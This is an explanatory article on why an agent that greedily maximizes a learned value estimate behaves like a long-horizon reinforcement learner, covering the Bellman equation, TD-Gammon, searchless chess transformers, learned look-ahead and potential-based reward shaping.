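# Why an agent that greedily maximizes a learned value estimate behaves like a long-horizon reinforcement learner

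## What are a zero-discount agent, a long-horizon agent and a value estimate?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use rewards to train a program, called the agent, to act. The agent picks an action, which changes its surroundings (the environment) and produces a number (the reward). Over many rounds, a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects larger rewards.

Most of the difficulty in reinforcement learning comes from delayed rewards. A chess player may give up a bishop now and win the game because of it twenty moves later, so a program that learned only from what it captured on its last move would play badly. Designers therefore usually train an agent on the sum of its present and future rewards. They can also train it on the next reward alone, but with ordinary rewards this usually makes it short-sighted.

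But the reward can itself be a forecast. Suppose that after each of the program's moves, a strong player estimates the program's chance of winning, and that estimate is the program's reward. The program still maximizes only its next reward, but it will give up the bishop whenever the sacrifice raises the estimate. If the estimates are right, it will play as well as a program that plans to the end of the game.

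### States, returns and values

A state is a description of the agent's situation that is complete enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. In chess, it is roughly the position on the board. An action is one of the options available in a state, and a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Real agents often see less than the full state. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The theory is simplest when the agent sees the full state, and the equivalence results start from that case.

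The return is the sum of the present reward and all later ones, with the later ones weighted down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

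Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends (provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. γ can also be read as the probability of surviving each step. At γ = 0.9, each step has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so the agent survives about ten steps on average. The equivalent time in seconds depends on the length of a step. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds.

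Much of this subject relies on the formula's recursive form. Everything after r₀ is γ times the return that starts one step later, so the return now equals the reward now plus γ times the next return.

Set γ to 0 and every term after r₀ disappears. A zero-discount agent, which many authors call greedy or myopic, is an agent that someone has trained or built to pick the action with the highest immediate reward or score. A long-horizon agent is one whose training maximizes the return over many steps, which in practice means a γ close to 1, or equal to 1 where the task is sure to end. (Greedy choice also raises a separate problem during learning, since an agent that never tries the options that look worse may never find out that one of them is better. That is a problem of exploration, and it arises at every discount factor.)

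*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for training agents without regard to later rewards, treats a step as ending when the agent receives either a reward or a response from the environment that its policy could take into account. A step can therefore be large, and an agent that considers only the next reward may still do a good deal of work to get it. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem in one step and the program itself in the next.

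A zero discount loses nothing in a contextual bandit, because actions there have no later consequences to count. The learner observes a situation, picks an action and receives a score, and the next situation doesn't depend on what it picked. Murphy's examples are online advertising and clinical trials. In advertising, the situation is the web page, the action is the choice of advertisement and the score is a click. In a clinical trial, the situation is the patient and the action is the treatment. Real problems may not fit this description. For example, a user who sees enough bad advertisements may stop visiting the page. Training with γ = 0 treats any problem as a contextual bandit, whether or not it is one.

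A value is an expected return. The policy value of a state, V^π(s), is the expected return from starting in state s and following policy π, which can be good or bad. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, even if π would have chosen a different action, and following π afterwards. The optimal values V*(s) and Q*(s, a) are the same quantities with the best possible policy in place of π. V^π(s) can be far below V*(s), for example when π is a beginner's way of playing chess and s is a winning position.

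Outside toy problems, nobody knows V or Q exactly. A value estimate is a learned approximation of one of them, now usually a neural network fitted to experience. It can be inaccurate, or it can accurately estimate the wrong quantity, such as a beginner's expected return when we want a master's.

### A three-state example

A problem with three states, no randomness, and a discount factor of 0.9 illustrates the definitions. In state A, the agent can end the episode with a reward of 2 or move to B with no reward. In B, it can end the episode with a reward of 3, or it can move to C or wait in B with no reward. In C, it can end the episode with a reward of 10 or with no reward. The last column gives the optimal value of each action.

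| State | Action | Reward now | What follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take 2 | 2 | end | 2 |
| A | go on | 0 | B | 8.1 |
| B | take 3 | 3 | end | 3 |
| B | go on | 0 | C | 9 |
| B | wait | 0 | B | 8.1 |
| C | take 10 | 10 | end | 10 |
| C | quit | 0 | end | 0 |

We can fill in that column by working backwards. At C the best action earns 10, so V*(C) = 10. Going on from B earns nothing now and leads to C one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. That beats taking 3, so V*(B) = 9. Waiting in B earns nothing and delays the 9 by one step, so it is worth only 8.1. Going on from A is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is V*(A). So from A the best plan is to go on twice and then take the 10.

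A zero-discount agent in A that receives the raw rewards compares 2 with 0 and takes the 2, which ends the episode. Its return at γ = 0.9 is 6.1 less than it could have been.

Recommender systems can make the same mistake. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it disillusions the user, who then engages less. If the user still trusts the system, clickbait is the best choice over a horizon of one step, but news is better over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues cite this as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

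An agent can be more or less short-sighted. Going on twice from A and taking the 10 is worth 10γ², which exceeds 2 once γ passes roughly 0.45. An agent with γ = 0.4 therefore still takes the 2 at A. If it started in B, though, it would go on to C, because the 10 would be worth 10 × 0.4 = 4, which is more than the 3 available in B.

The zero-discount agent also shows how policy value and optimal value differ. On the raw rewards, its policy is to take whatever is on offer, which is 2 at A, 3 at B and 10 at C. Under that policy, B has a value of only 3 because the agent would stop there, so going on from A and then following the policy has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the best choices followed instead, going on from A would have a value of 8.1. A value estimate fitted to records of this agent's behaviour would tend towards 2.7.

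Now suppose the same agent receives each action's Q* from the table instead of the raw reward. At A it compares 2 with 8.1 and goes on. At B it compares 3, 9 and 8.1 and goes on again. At C it takes the 10. A long-horizon agent with γ = 0.9 follows the same path on the raw rewards. The zero-discount agent doesn't need to add up future rewards, because correct optimal values already include what the best later actions will earn.

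### Three things that "horizon" can mean

Whether the agent that walks to C is short-sighted depends on what "horizon" means. People use the word for at least three different things, which lead to different answers in this case.

One sense of "horizon" is the horizon of the optimizer, meaning how many later rewards the training or planning procedure adds up when it compares actions. The discount factor sets it. For the agent that receives Q*, it is one step, as it is for the agent that took the 2. Even this sense is ambiguous, as Carroll and colleagues explain for finite horizons. A two-step horizon may mean that the episode lasts two steps, or that the agent looks two steps ahead, acts, and then looks two steps ahead again from its new state.

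The three-state example shows how these readings differ. If the episode lasts two steps, the best the agent can do from A is to go on and take the 3, worth 2.7. If it instead re-plans at every step, looking two steps ahead each time, it still goes on from A to reach the 3. Once it is in B, however, the 10 is only two steps away, so it goes on to C. It then collects a reward three actions from where it began, even though it never looks more than two steps ahead.

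"Horizon" can also describe the information in the reward, meaning how far into the future the facts it depends on lie. The reward of 2 at A depends only on A, while the 8.1 for going on is based on a reward two steps later. Farquhar and colleagues build their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), on this distinction. They split the reward into an instantaneous part and an approval part, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and then optimize the total one step at a time. An agent's foresight can then come from the optimization, the approval, or both, in proportions the designer chooses. MONA combines a short horizon for the optimizer with a long one for the reward.

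The same split occurs in systems whose builders did not intend it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 recommended videos to maximize the watch time of the user's whole session. Each recommendation was a one-step choice, but a session's watch time depends on everything the user and the recommender do afterwards. They argue that the effective horizon of such a system is best thought of as the longest horizon in the metrics it optimizes, if its operators keep retraining it on the data it generates and its predictions are accurate enough.

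Finally, the reach of an agent's behaviour is how far apart its actions and their payoffs are. An observer could measure this without knowing anything about the training. The γ = 0.9 agent on raw rewards and the γ = 0 agent on Q* both pass up 2 at A and collect 10 at C, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

An agent's behaviour can lead to distant outcomes even when its optimizer and its rewards cover only the present step. Suppose the example also had small rewards for individual moves, 2.5 for going on from A and 3.5 for going on from B. A zero-discount agent would then go all the way to C, although each reward concerns only the present step. Farquhar and colleagues note that training a language model to predict the next word fragment produces a model that writes coherent paragraphs, and they expect myopically trained agents to have policies that work over longer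 time spans even if nobody intended this.

A long-horizon agent can also look as impatient as a zero-discount agent. If the immediate payment at A were 9 instead of 2, the long-horizon agent with γ = 0.9 would take it on the first move, since 9 is greater than 8.1.

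## Why is the action with the highest value estimate also the best long-run choice?

In the three-state example, the agent that received Q* as its reward walked to C, just as the long-horizon agent did. This result generalizes because optimal values always satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s.

In words, the optimal value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the optimal value of the state that this action leads to. With s′ for the next state and E for the average over any chance involved:

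V*(s) = max over a of E[r + γV*(s′)]

The version for action values is:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ × max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

The return from a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. If an agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, it collects r now and, on average, V*(s′) from the next state on, so the action is worth E[r + γV*(s′)], which is Q*(s, a). V*(s) must equal the largest Q*(s, a), because the best policy has to start with some action, and if another action were worth more, an agent could take it, act optimally afterwards and beat the best possible policy.

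In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto state that in problems with finitely many states, actions and rewards, some policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. The same policy is therefore best wherever the agent starts. They add that, for these problems, the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so any values that satisfy it are the correct ones.

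### Why being greedy on Q* loses nothing

Let g be a policy that picks an action with the highest Q* in every state. We can show that g earns V* by comparing it with agents that follow g for a while and then switch to an optimal policy.

1. An agent follows g for one step and then switches. By the definition of Q*, its expected return is the highest Q* in its state, which is V*(s). It loses nothing.
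2. An agent follows g for two steps and then switches. From its second state on, it is doing exactly what the agent in step 1 did, so it can expect V*(s′) from there. Its total is E[r + γV*(s′)] for a greedy first action, which is again V*(s).
3. The same reasoning covers three steps, four steps, and any number n.
4. An agent follows g forever. Its rewards differ from those of the agent that switches after n steps only from that point on, and those later rewards carry a weight of γⁿ or less. If no reward is larger than R in size, the two expected returns differ by at most 2γⁿR/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = 10, that is about 0.005 after 100 steps, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The return of g doesn't depend on n, so the difference must be exactly zero.

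The agent in step 4 compares only the value estimates for its current state. Sutton and Barto describe V* as making the long-term return "locally and immediately available", and note that any policy that chooses only among the highest-valued actions is optimal, however it breaks ties.

Step 4 needs γ to be below 1, or an episode that is sure to end. In the three-state example with γ = 1, going on from B and waiting in B are both worth 10, because delay doesn't reduce the reward. A greedy agent could break this tie by waiting every time, and it would then get nothing. Steps 1 to 3 still hold, because waiting any finite number of times and then going on is worth 10. The equation also no longer has a single solution, since V(B) = max(3, 10, V(B)) holds for any V(B) of 10 or more. A chess program described below has a version of this problem.

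### The running example, checked against the equation

With γ = 0.9 again, the Q* values found earlier by working backwards all satisfy the equation. Only the 8.1 for waiting in B looks circular, because waiting leads back to B and so its value depends on V*(B). If waiting were the best action in B, V*(B) would equal 0.9 × V*(B), which is possible only if V*(B) is 0. But the agent can take 3 in B, so waiting can't be best, and V*(B) is the value of going on. The 8.1 is therefore the value of waiting once and then playing optimally, while an agent that waited at every step would get 0.

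Sutton and Barto list three conditions for solving the Bellman optimality equation directly: accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computing power, and a state that contains everything relevant from the past. Practical problems rarely meet all three, so the agent usually has to act greedily on an estimate. Backgammon, for example, meets the first and third, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated that solving the equation for it would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

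### Paying Q, or paying the reward plus V

A designer can account for the future in the agent's reward by using either an estimate of Q(s, a) or the immediate reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state, r + γV(s′). With correct optimal values, the two forms are equal on average, and the proof covers both, but they place different requirements on the agent and the designer.

An agent that has Q needs no model of its environment, because it can pick the available action with the highest value without knowing where any action leads. In Sutton and Barto's description, Q* stores the results of all the one-step lookaheads in advance. However, the agent has to learn a larger function, with one value for every action in every state instead of one per state.

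An agent that has only V must work out which state each action would lead to before it acts. This one-step lookahead requires a model of the environment. In a board game, the rules are the model. In other settings, the agent may have to learn one.

During training, the designer doesn't need a model if they let the agent act, observe the next state, and then give a reward of r + γV(s′). This reward is noisy if chance affects the outcome. Suppose that going on from A reached B only half the time and otherwise ended the episode with nothing. The Q* of going on would be 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05, still better than taking the 2. But the agent would receive 8.1 on some tries and 0 on others, so it would have to average over many tries to tell that going on was better.

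### Only the order matters

A greedy agent uses Q only to find the highest number in its present state. Any change that keeps the order of the actions within each state therefore leaves its behaviour alone. In the example, scores of 0 and 1 at A, 1, 3 and 2 at B, and 1 and 0 at C produce the same walk to the 10 as the true values do. A designer could also add 1,000 to every score in B and subtract 50 from every score in A. (Reward shaping, the subject of the next section, relies on a related freedom.)

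V can be changed less freely without altering the agent's choice, because the agent compares the values of different next states with each other and with the rewards it can take immediately. If 8 is subtracted from the values of B and C, the agent at A compares 2 with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and takes the immediate reward of 2.

A small error in the value estimate can also change which action ranks highest. At γ = 0.99, going on from B is worth 9.9 and waiting is worth 9.801. If the estimate for waiting is just 0.1 too high, waiting ranks first, so the agent waits at every step and never collects the 10. A later section covers how much reward such errors lose in general.

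### Backgammon: an estimate in place of search

Early evidence that greedy choice works with learned estimates came from backgammon in the 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program whose neural network takes a board position and estimates how likely each side is to win, either normally or by a gammon, which counts double. The network learned by playing against itself. To choose a move, the program scores the position each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best expected outcome. This is the V form of the method, with all reward coming at the end of the game. Tesauro points out that games make this easy because an action is just a choice among the legal next positions.

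TD-Gammon could not realistically search deeply. Backgammon has 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each, which gives several hundred continuations per ply (one move by one side), compared with 30 to 40 in chess. The quality of TD-Gammon's play therefore depended almost entirely on its value estimates.

Version 1.0 played 51 games against three of the world's leading players in 1991 and lost by a total of 13 points, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost by 7 points over 38 games against top players in 1992. Version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. Between versions 1.0 and 2.0, Tesauro added a 2-ply search, which also takes the opponent's reply into account, and trained the network for much longer. It's unclear from these results how much the extra ply contributed, because the two changes came together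 and 40 games is a small sample in a game with dice.

A later paper on the program, *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), separates the effects of the value estimate and lookahead more clearly. According to its abstract, the program's positional judgement rivals that of human experts without any lookahead, and with shallow lookahead it plays better than the best humans. In 1995, Tesauro had predicted that searching a third ply would remove many of the program's remaining endgame errors.

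*On-Line Policy Improvement Using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) went further and used simulated play to choose among the moves. The base players ranged from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon. The error rate fell substantially in every case, sometimes by a factor of five or more.

If the value estimate were exactly right, the greedy choice would already be optimal and search would not help. An improvement from search is therefore evidence that the estimate has errors that change the order of the moves.

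Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon's value estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. The program still chose well because its choice depended only on how the estimates ranked the moves, and its errors were correlated. The positions it compared on a given turn were all small changes from the same position, so the network misjudged them by about the same amount, and most of the error canceled in the comparison.

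### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test, because much of it seems to depend on calculating ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict action values, then played chess by choosing the move with the highest predicted value.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" uses 10 million human games from the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion action values, each an estimated chance of winning. The paper then trains transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with up to 270 million parameters to predict these values. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without any explicit search.

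The team compared the program with two engines that learned through self-play, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Each has a value network that can either choose moves by one-step lookahead or guide a search of 400 simulated continuations per move. The table gives each player's rating in a tournament among the programs and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles it solved completely.

| Player | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
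|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

On the puzzles, the transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with search. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a puzzle requires a whole sequence of correct moves, so a program that cannot plan explicitly needs value estimates good enough to follow greedily. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) had closed the gap in puzzle performance between such a transformer and AlphaZero with search by using a training target that spreads some of its weight over neighbouring values, instead of treating every wrong value as equally wrong.

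In full games the gap was larger. Search added 478 rating points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, and the transformer was rated 412 points below the Stockfish it had learned from. With a 400-point gap, the stronger player scores about ten points for each point the weaker player scores. The estimates are therefore good but clearly not equal to Q*.

The network's main result was a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on Lichess it was rated only 2299, and Ruoss and colleagues claim grandmaster level only against humans. To explain the gap, they suggest that the two pools of players may not be comparable, that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

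They also used a smaller network to compare the two forms of value estimate. The network trained to predict action values solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, the one that predicted state values and looked one move ahead solved 77.5%, and the one trained to imitate Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. But the action-value network had about 30 times as many training examples, because every position has many legal moves. A run with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that the extra examples explained its lead.

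Two faults in the program's play match gaps in the assumptions of the proof. One is that it sometimes fails to finish won games. The win percentages carry no discount for delay, and the team recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a checkmate in three moves gets the same score as one in five. The program sometimes switched between winning plans and could then draw or even lose. The agent that waits in B at γ = 1 has the same problem. To fix this, the team let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

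The other fault comes from an incomplete state. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input contains the current position but not the earlier ones. The team had the program check whether its next move would cause such a draw and, if so, score that move at 50%. This doesn't help the program avoid being forced into a repetition several moves later, because the state lacks the information it would need.

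Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, later designed a searchless network for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues had aimed to copy a search engine. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that such networks beat their own at similar size, with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network called BT4 and rates it as a grandmaster without any search. In the paper's test, BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, but the opponent was well below grandmaster strength, so the match is weak evidence that BT4 is at that level. BT4 also chooses moves with its policy network, which outputs a probability for each move, not a value. Its play is therefore evidence that a network can play strongly without explicit search, but only indirect evidence about greedy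 choice on values.

### Where does the foresight come from?

Much of the lookahead happened before play began. Each of Stockfish's labels for the chess transformer came from a search, and together they took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation. TD-Gammon learned its estimates from a great many complete games. Tesauro described the program as replacing deep search during play with heavy computation during training.

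But the transformer can't simply have memorized the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in the chess study appeared in its training data. It had to compute values for the rest, and might have done so partly through a kind of lookahead inside the network during a single evaluation.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. They chose puzzles with a single best line that are hard to judge without considering future moves, and they reported three findings:

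- Interfering with the network's internal activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of the present move.
- Some of its attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, carried information between the squares of earlier and later moves.
- A simple probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

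The interference experiments are stronger evidence than the probe because they show that the network's choice depends on the information, not just that the information is present. The team calls the result an existence proof, which is fair because they selected the positions where lookahead was most likely.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, where a correct solution is lost before the network's final output, and concludes that learned preferences can override the lookahead. A network may therefore contain something like a search without acting on it.

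These experiments all concern Leela's policy network. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues may not do the same, since it learned to predict values from Stockfish's labels. With the number of parameters held fixed, its puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. This is weak evidence that it does, because more layers would give a network more room to compute one move after another. But they help with many other things too, and the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one.

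The Bellman argument holds whether or not the agent looks ahead to compute its scores. The three-state agent can act from a stored list of seven numbers, while a chess network may compute several moves ahead to produce each score. Both choose the action with the highest score for the present step, and how good that choice is in the long run depends on how accurate the scores are.

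## What does reward shaping prove about moving future reward into the present?

The Bellman argument covers an agent that ignores later rewards and scores each action by Q*, but not a more far-sighted agent that acts on the same scores. Research on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to help an agent learn faster, produced a stronger result that covers both.

Designers usually add shaping rewards when the real reward is rare, for example when a robot is rewarded only for reaching its goal. These extra rewards can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

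In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. An agent that goes forward and back gains 1 each time, and with no discounting it can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the round trip gives −2, as it did before the extra rewards.

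### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this repair. The designer picks any function Φ (phi) of the state, called the potential, and adds to each reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present state:

shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that the shaped problem and the original problem have the same optimal policies, whatever the potential is. (Φ has to be bounded, and problems that end need an extra condition, which comes up below.)

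To prove it, write out the return on the shaped rewards:

(r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁). The second bracket contains −Φ(s₁) and carries a weight of γ, so the two terms cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential, and mathematicians call a sum that collapses like this telescoping. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the result for any sequence of T steps:

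shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

If γ is below 1 and the agent acts forever, the last term shrinks to zero. The only remaining difference is Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which the agent's choices can't affect. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

The three-state example can show this with potentials chosen almost at random, such as 4 for A, 1 for B, 5 for C and 0 for the end of the episode. The table compares four plans that start from A, with γ = 0.9.

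| Plan from A | Return on raw rewards | Shaped rewards, in order | Return on shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| take 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| go on, take 3 | 2.7 | −3.1, 2 | −1.3 |
| go on, go on, take 10 | 8.1 | −3.1, 3.5, 5 | 4.1 |
| go on, wait, go on, take 10 | 7.29 | −3.1, −0.1, 3.5, 5 | 3.29 |

Shaping lowers every return by 4, the potential of A, so the long-horizon agent still prefers the same plan. The potentials are misleading because A has a higher potential than B, although B is closer to the reward of 10, but this doesn't change the agent's preference.

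Shaping lowers both V^π(s) and Q^π(s, a) by Φ(s) for every policy π, so the gaps between actions in the same state don't change. Klassen notes that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls 1 short of the best return in the original problem also falls 1 short in the shaped one. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in 2025, credit the idea of shaping to Skinner, who wrote in 1938 about guiding animals towards complex behaviour, and the formal description to Porteus, who in 1975 published a result similar to that of Ng and colleagues.

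### Is any other extra reward safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer adds rewards that are not potential-based, then in some environment those rewards make the agent prefer a worse policy.

A bonus that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environment, but not necessarily in every one. Suppose a designer adds 1 to the reward for taking the 10 in C. This bonus isn't potential-based, because taking the 10 and quitting both lead from C to the end, so a potential-based bonus would be the same for both. It does no harm in the example, where the agent now compares 11 with 0. But if quitting paid 10.5, the bonus would make the agent take the 10 when it should quit. A designer can tell that such a bonus is safe only by already knowing a good deal about the problem.

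The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which states can follow which. Jenner and colleagues point out that designers usually know more than that. A designer may know that a robot moves on a grid and can't jump across it, and be unsure only about where the walls are. They prove that the converse still holds under a much weaker condition: wherever two different next states are possible, the designer can't rule out that the agent has separate actions leading to each of them. So partial knowledge of this kind does not make any further additive rewards safe. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, but that is not an addition.)

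### Using the optimal value as the potential

The theorem allows any potential, including V*. The shaped reward is then r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). On average, the first two terms equal Q*(s, a), so the agent's average reward for an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the amount by which the action falls short of the best one. (It has the same form as the TD error, which a later section covers.) For the three-state example, this gives:

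| State | Action | Reward now | + 0.9 × V* of next state | − V* of this state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take 2 | 2 | 0 | 8.1 | −6.1 |
| A | go on | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| B | take 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | −6 |
| B | go on | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | wait | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| C | take 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | quit | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

In the shaped problem, the best action in each state earns exactly 0 and every other action earns less. No return can therefore be above 0, and an agent that always picks the best action gets exactly 0, so the optimal value of every state is 0. The best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward.

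Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, state this result for an agent that minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward. They conclude that shaping with a perfect value function shortens the planning horizon to one step, because solving the original problem becomes the same as choosing the action with the lowest immediate shaped cost in every state.

Even taking the 10 in C earns nothing in the shaped problem, because the potential of C already included it. Quitting loses the full 10 immediately. The shaped reward therefore penalizes a mistake on the step where the agent makes it, even when the original reward would have come many steps later.

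### One reward for every discount factor

The shaped reward guarantees good behaviour from both long-horizon and zero-discount agents. At γ = 0, the agent in A compares −6.1 with 0 and goes on. At γ = 0.9, it also counts later rewards, but the most they can add is 0, so it compares the same two numbers.

The same reasoning holds for any discount factor from 0 to 1. Each reward is at most 0 on average, so no weighting of later rewards can make up for a bad action. A designer can therefore train an agent on this reward without knowing how far ahead the agent looks. The reasoning fails if the reward is the value itself instead of the change in value, as the next section shows.

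This requires separating two uses of γ. The 0.9 in the shaped reward and in V* is part of the designer's goal and stays fixed. The agent can then use any discount factor to add up the shaped rewards.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't prove this by itself, because it assumes that the agent's discount equals the one in the shaping term. With the arbitrary potentials used earlier (4, 1 and 5), a long-horizon agent with γ = 0.9 still walks to the 10, but a zero-discount agent in A would get −2 for taking the 2 and −3.1 for going on, so it takes the 2. An arbitrary potential does no harm to an agent that looks far enough ahead. V* also makes a short-sighted agent act like a long-horizon one, which an arbitrary potential doesn't do. In practice, estimates of V* are always imperfect, and a later section covers how much those errors hurt performance.

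### Does V* make learning as easy as possible?

Ng and colleagues suggested V*, or an approximation of it, as a good potential. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, argue that V* is the best possible potential for credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions caused a later success or failure. With V* as the potential, the agent can recognize a mistake from the reward for that single action, and a learning procedure can discourage any action with a negative reward without having to account for possible later benefits.

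The argument is sound for average rewards, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, but shaping doesn't remove the randomness in individual rewards. In the earlier variant where going on from A reaches B only half the time, going on gives a shaped reward of +4.05 or −4.05 with equal chance, while taking the 2 always gives −2.05.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that even with V* as the potential, learning speed depends heavily on the agent's initial values. They trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid using Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and corrects it after every step.

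- With every entry starting at 1, each action looked disappointing once the agent had tried it, so the agent kept moving on to others. It had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.
- With every entry starting at −1, the first action the agent tried in a state tended to look better than the untried ones, even if it was a poor one. This agent also failed to settle.
- With every entry starting at 0, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because untried actions looked exactly as good as the best ones.

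A starting value very close to zero worked best. The paper gives it as 0.01, but its explanation implies a value slightly below zero, so that the best action stands out as soon as the agent tries it. Shaping with V* lets a single reward show which action is best, but the agent still has to try that action and notice that it is better.

### Shaping as a better starting guess

Starting values matter so much because, for a learner of this kind, shaping has the same effect as setting them. Wiewiora (2003) proved this for Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, a Q-learner moves its entry Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ × (the highest entry for s′).

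Wiewiora compares two learners that go through the same experiences. The first starts with some table of values and receives shaped rewards. The second starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, and receives only the original rewards.

1. At the start, neither learner has changed its table, so the changes are equal.
2. Suppose the changes have been equal so far. Then every entry of the second table is still exactly Φ(s) higher than the matching entry of the first.
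3. On the next experience, the first learner's correction is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus γ times its highest entry for s′, minus its entry for s and a.
4. The second learner receives only r. But its highest entry for s′ is higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to its correction, and its entry for s and a is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). The correction is the same, so the changes remain equal.

In any given state, the two learners' tables differ by the same amount for every action. Most ways of choosing actions, including greedy choice and the common methods that add some random exploration, depend only on the differences between a state's entries. With these methods, the two learners therefore choose each action with the same probability.

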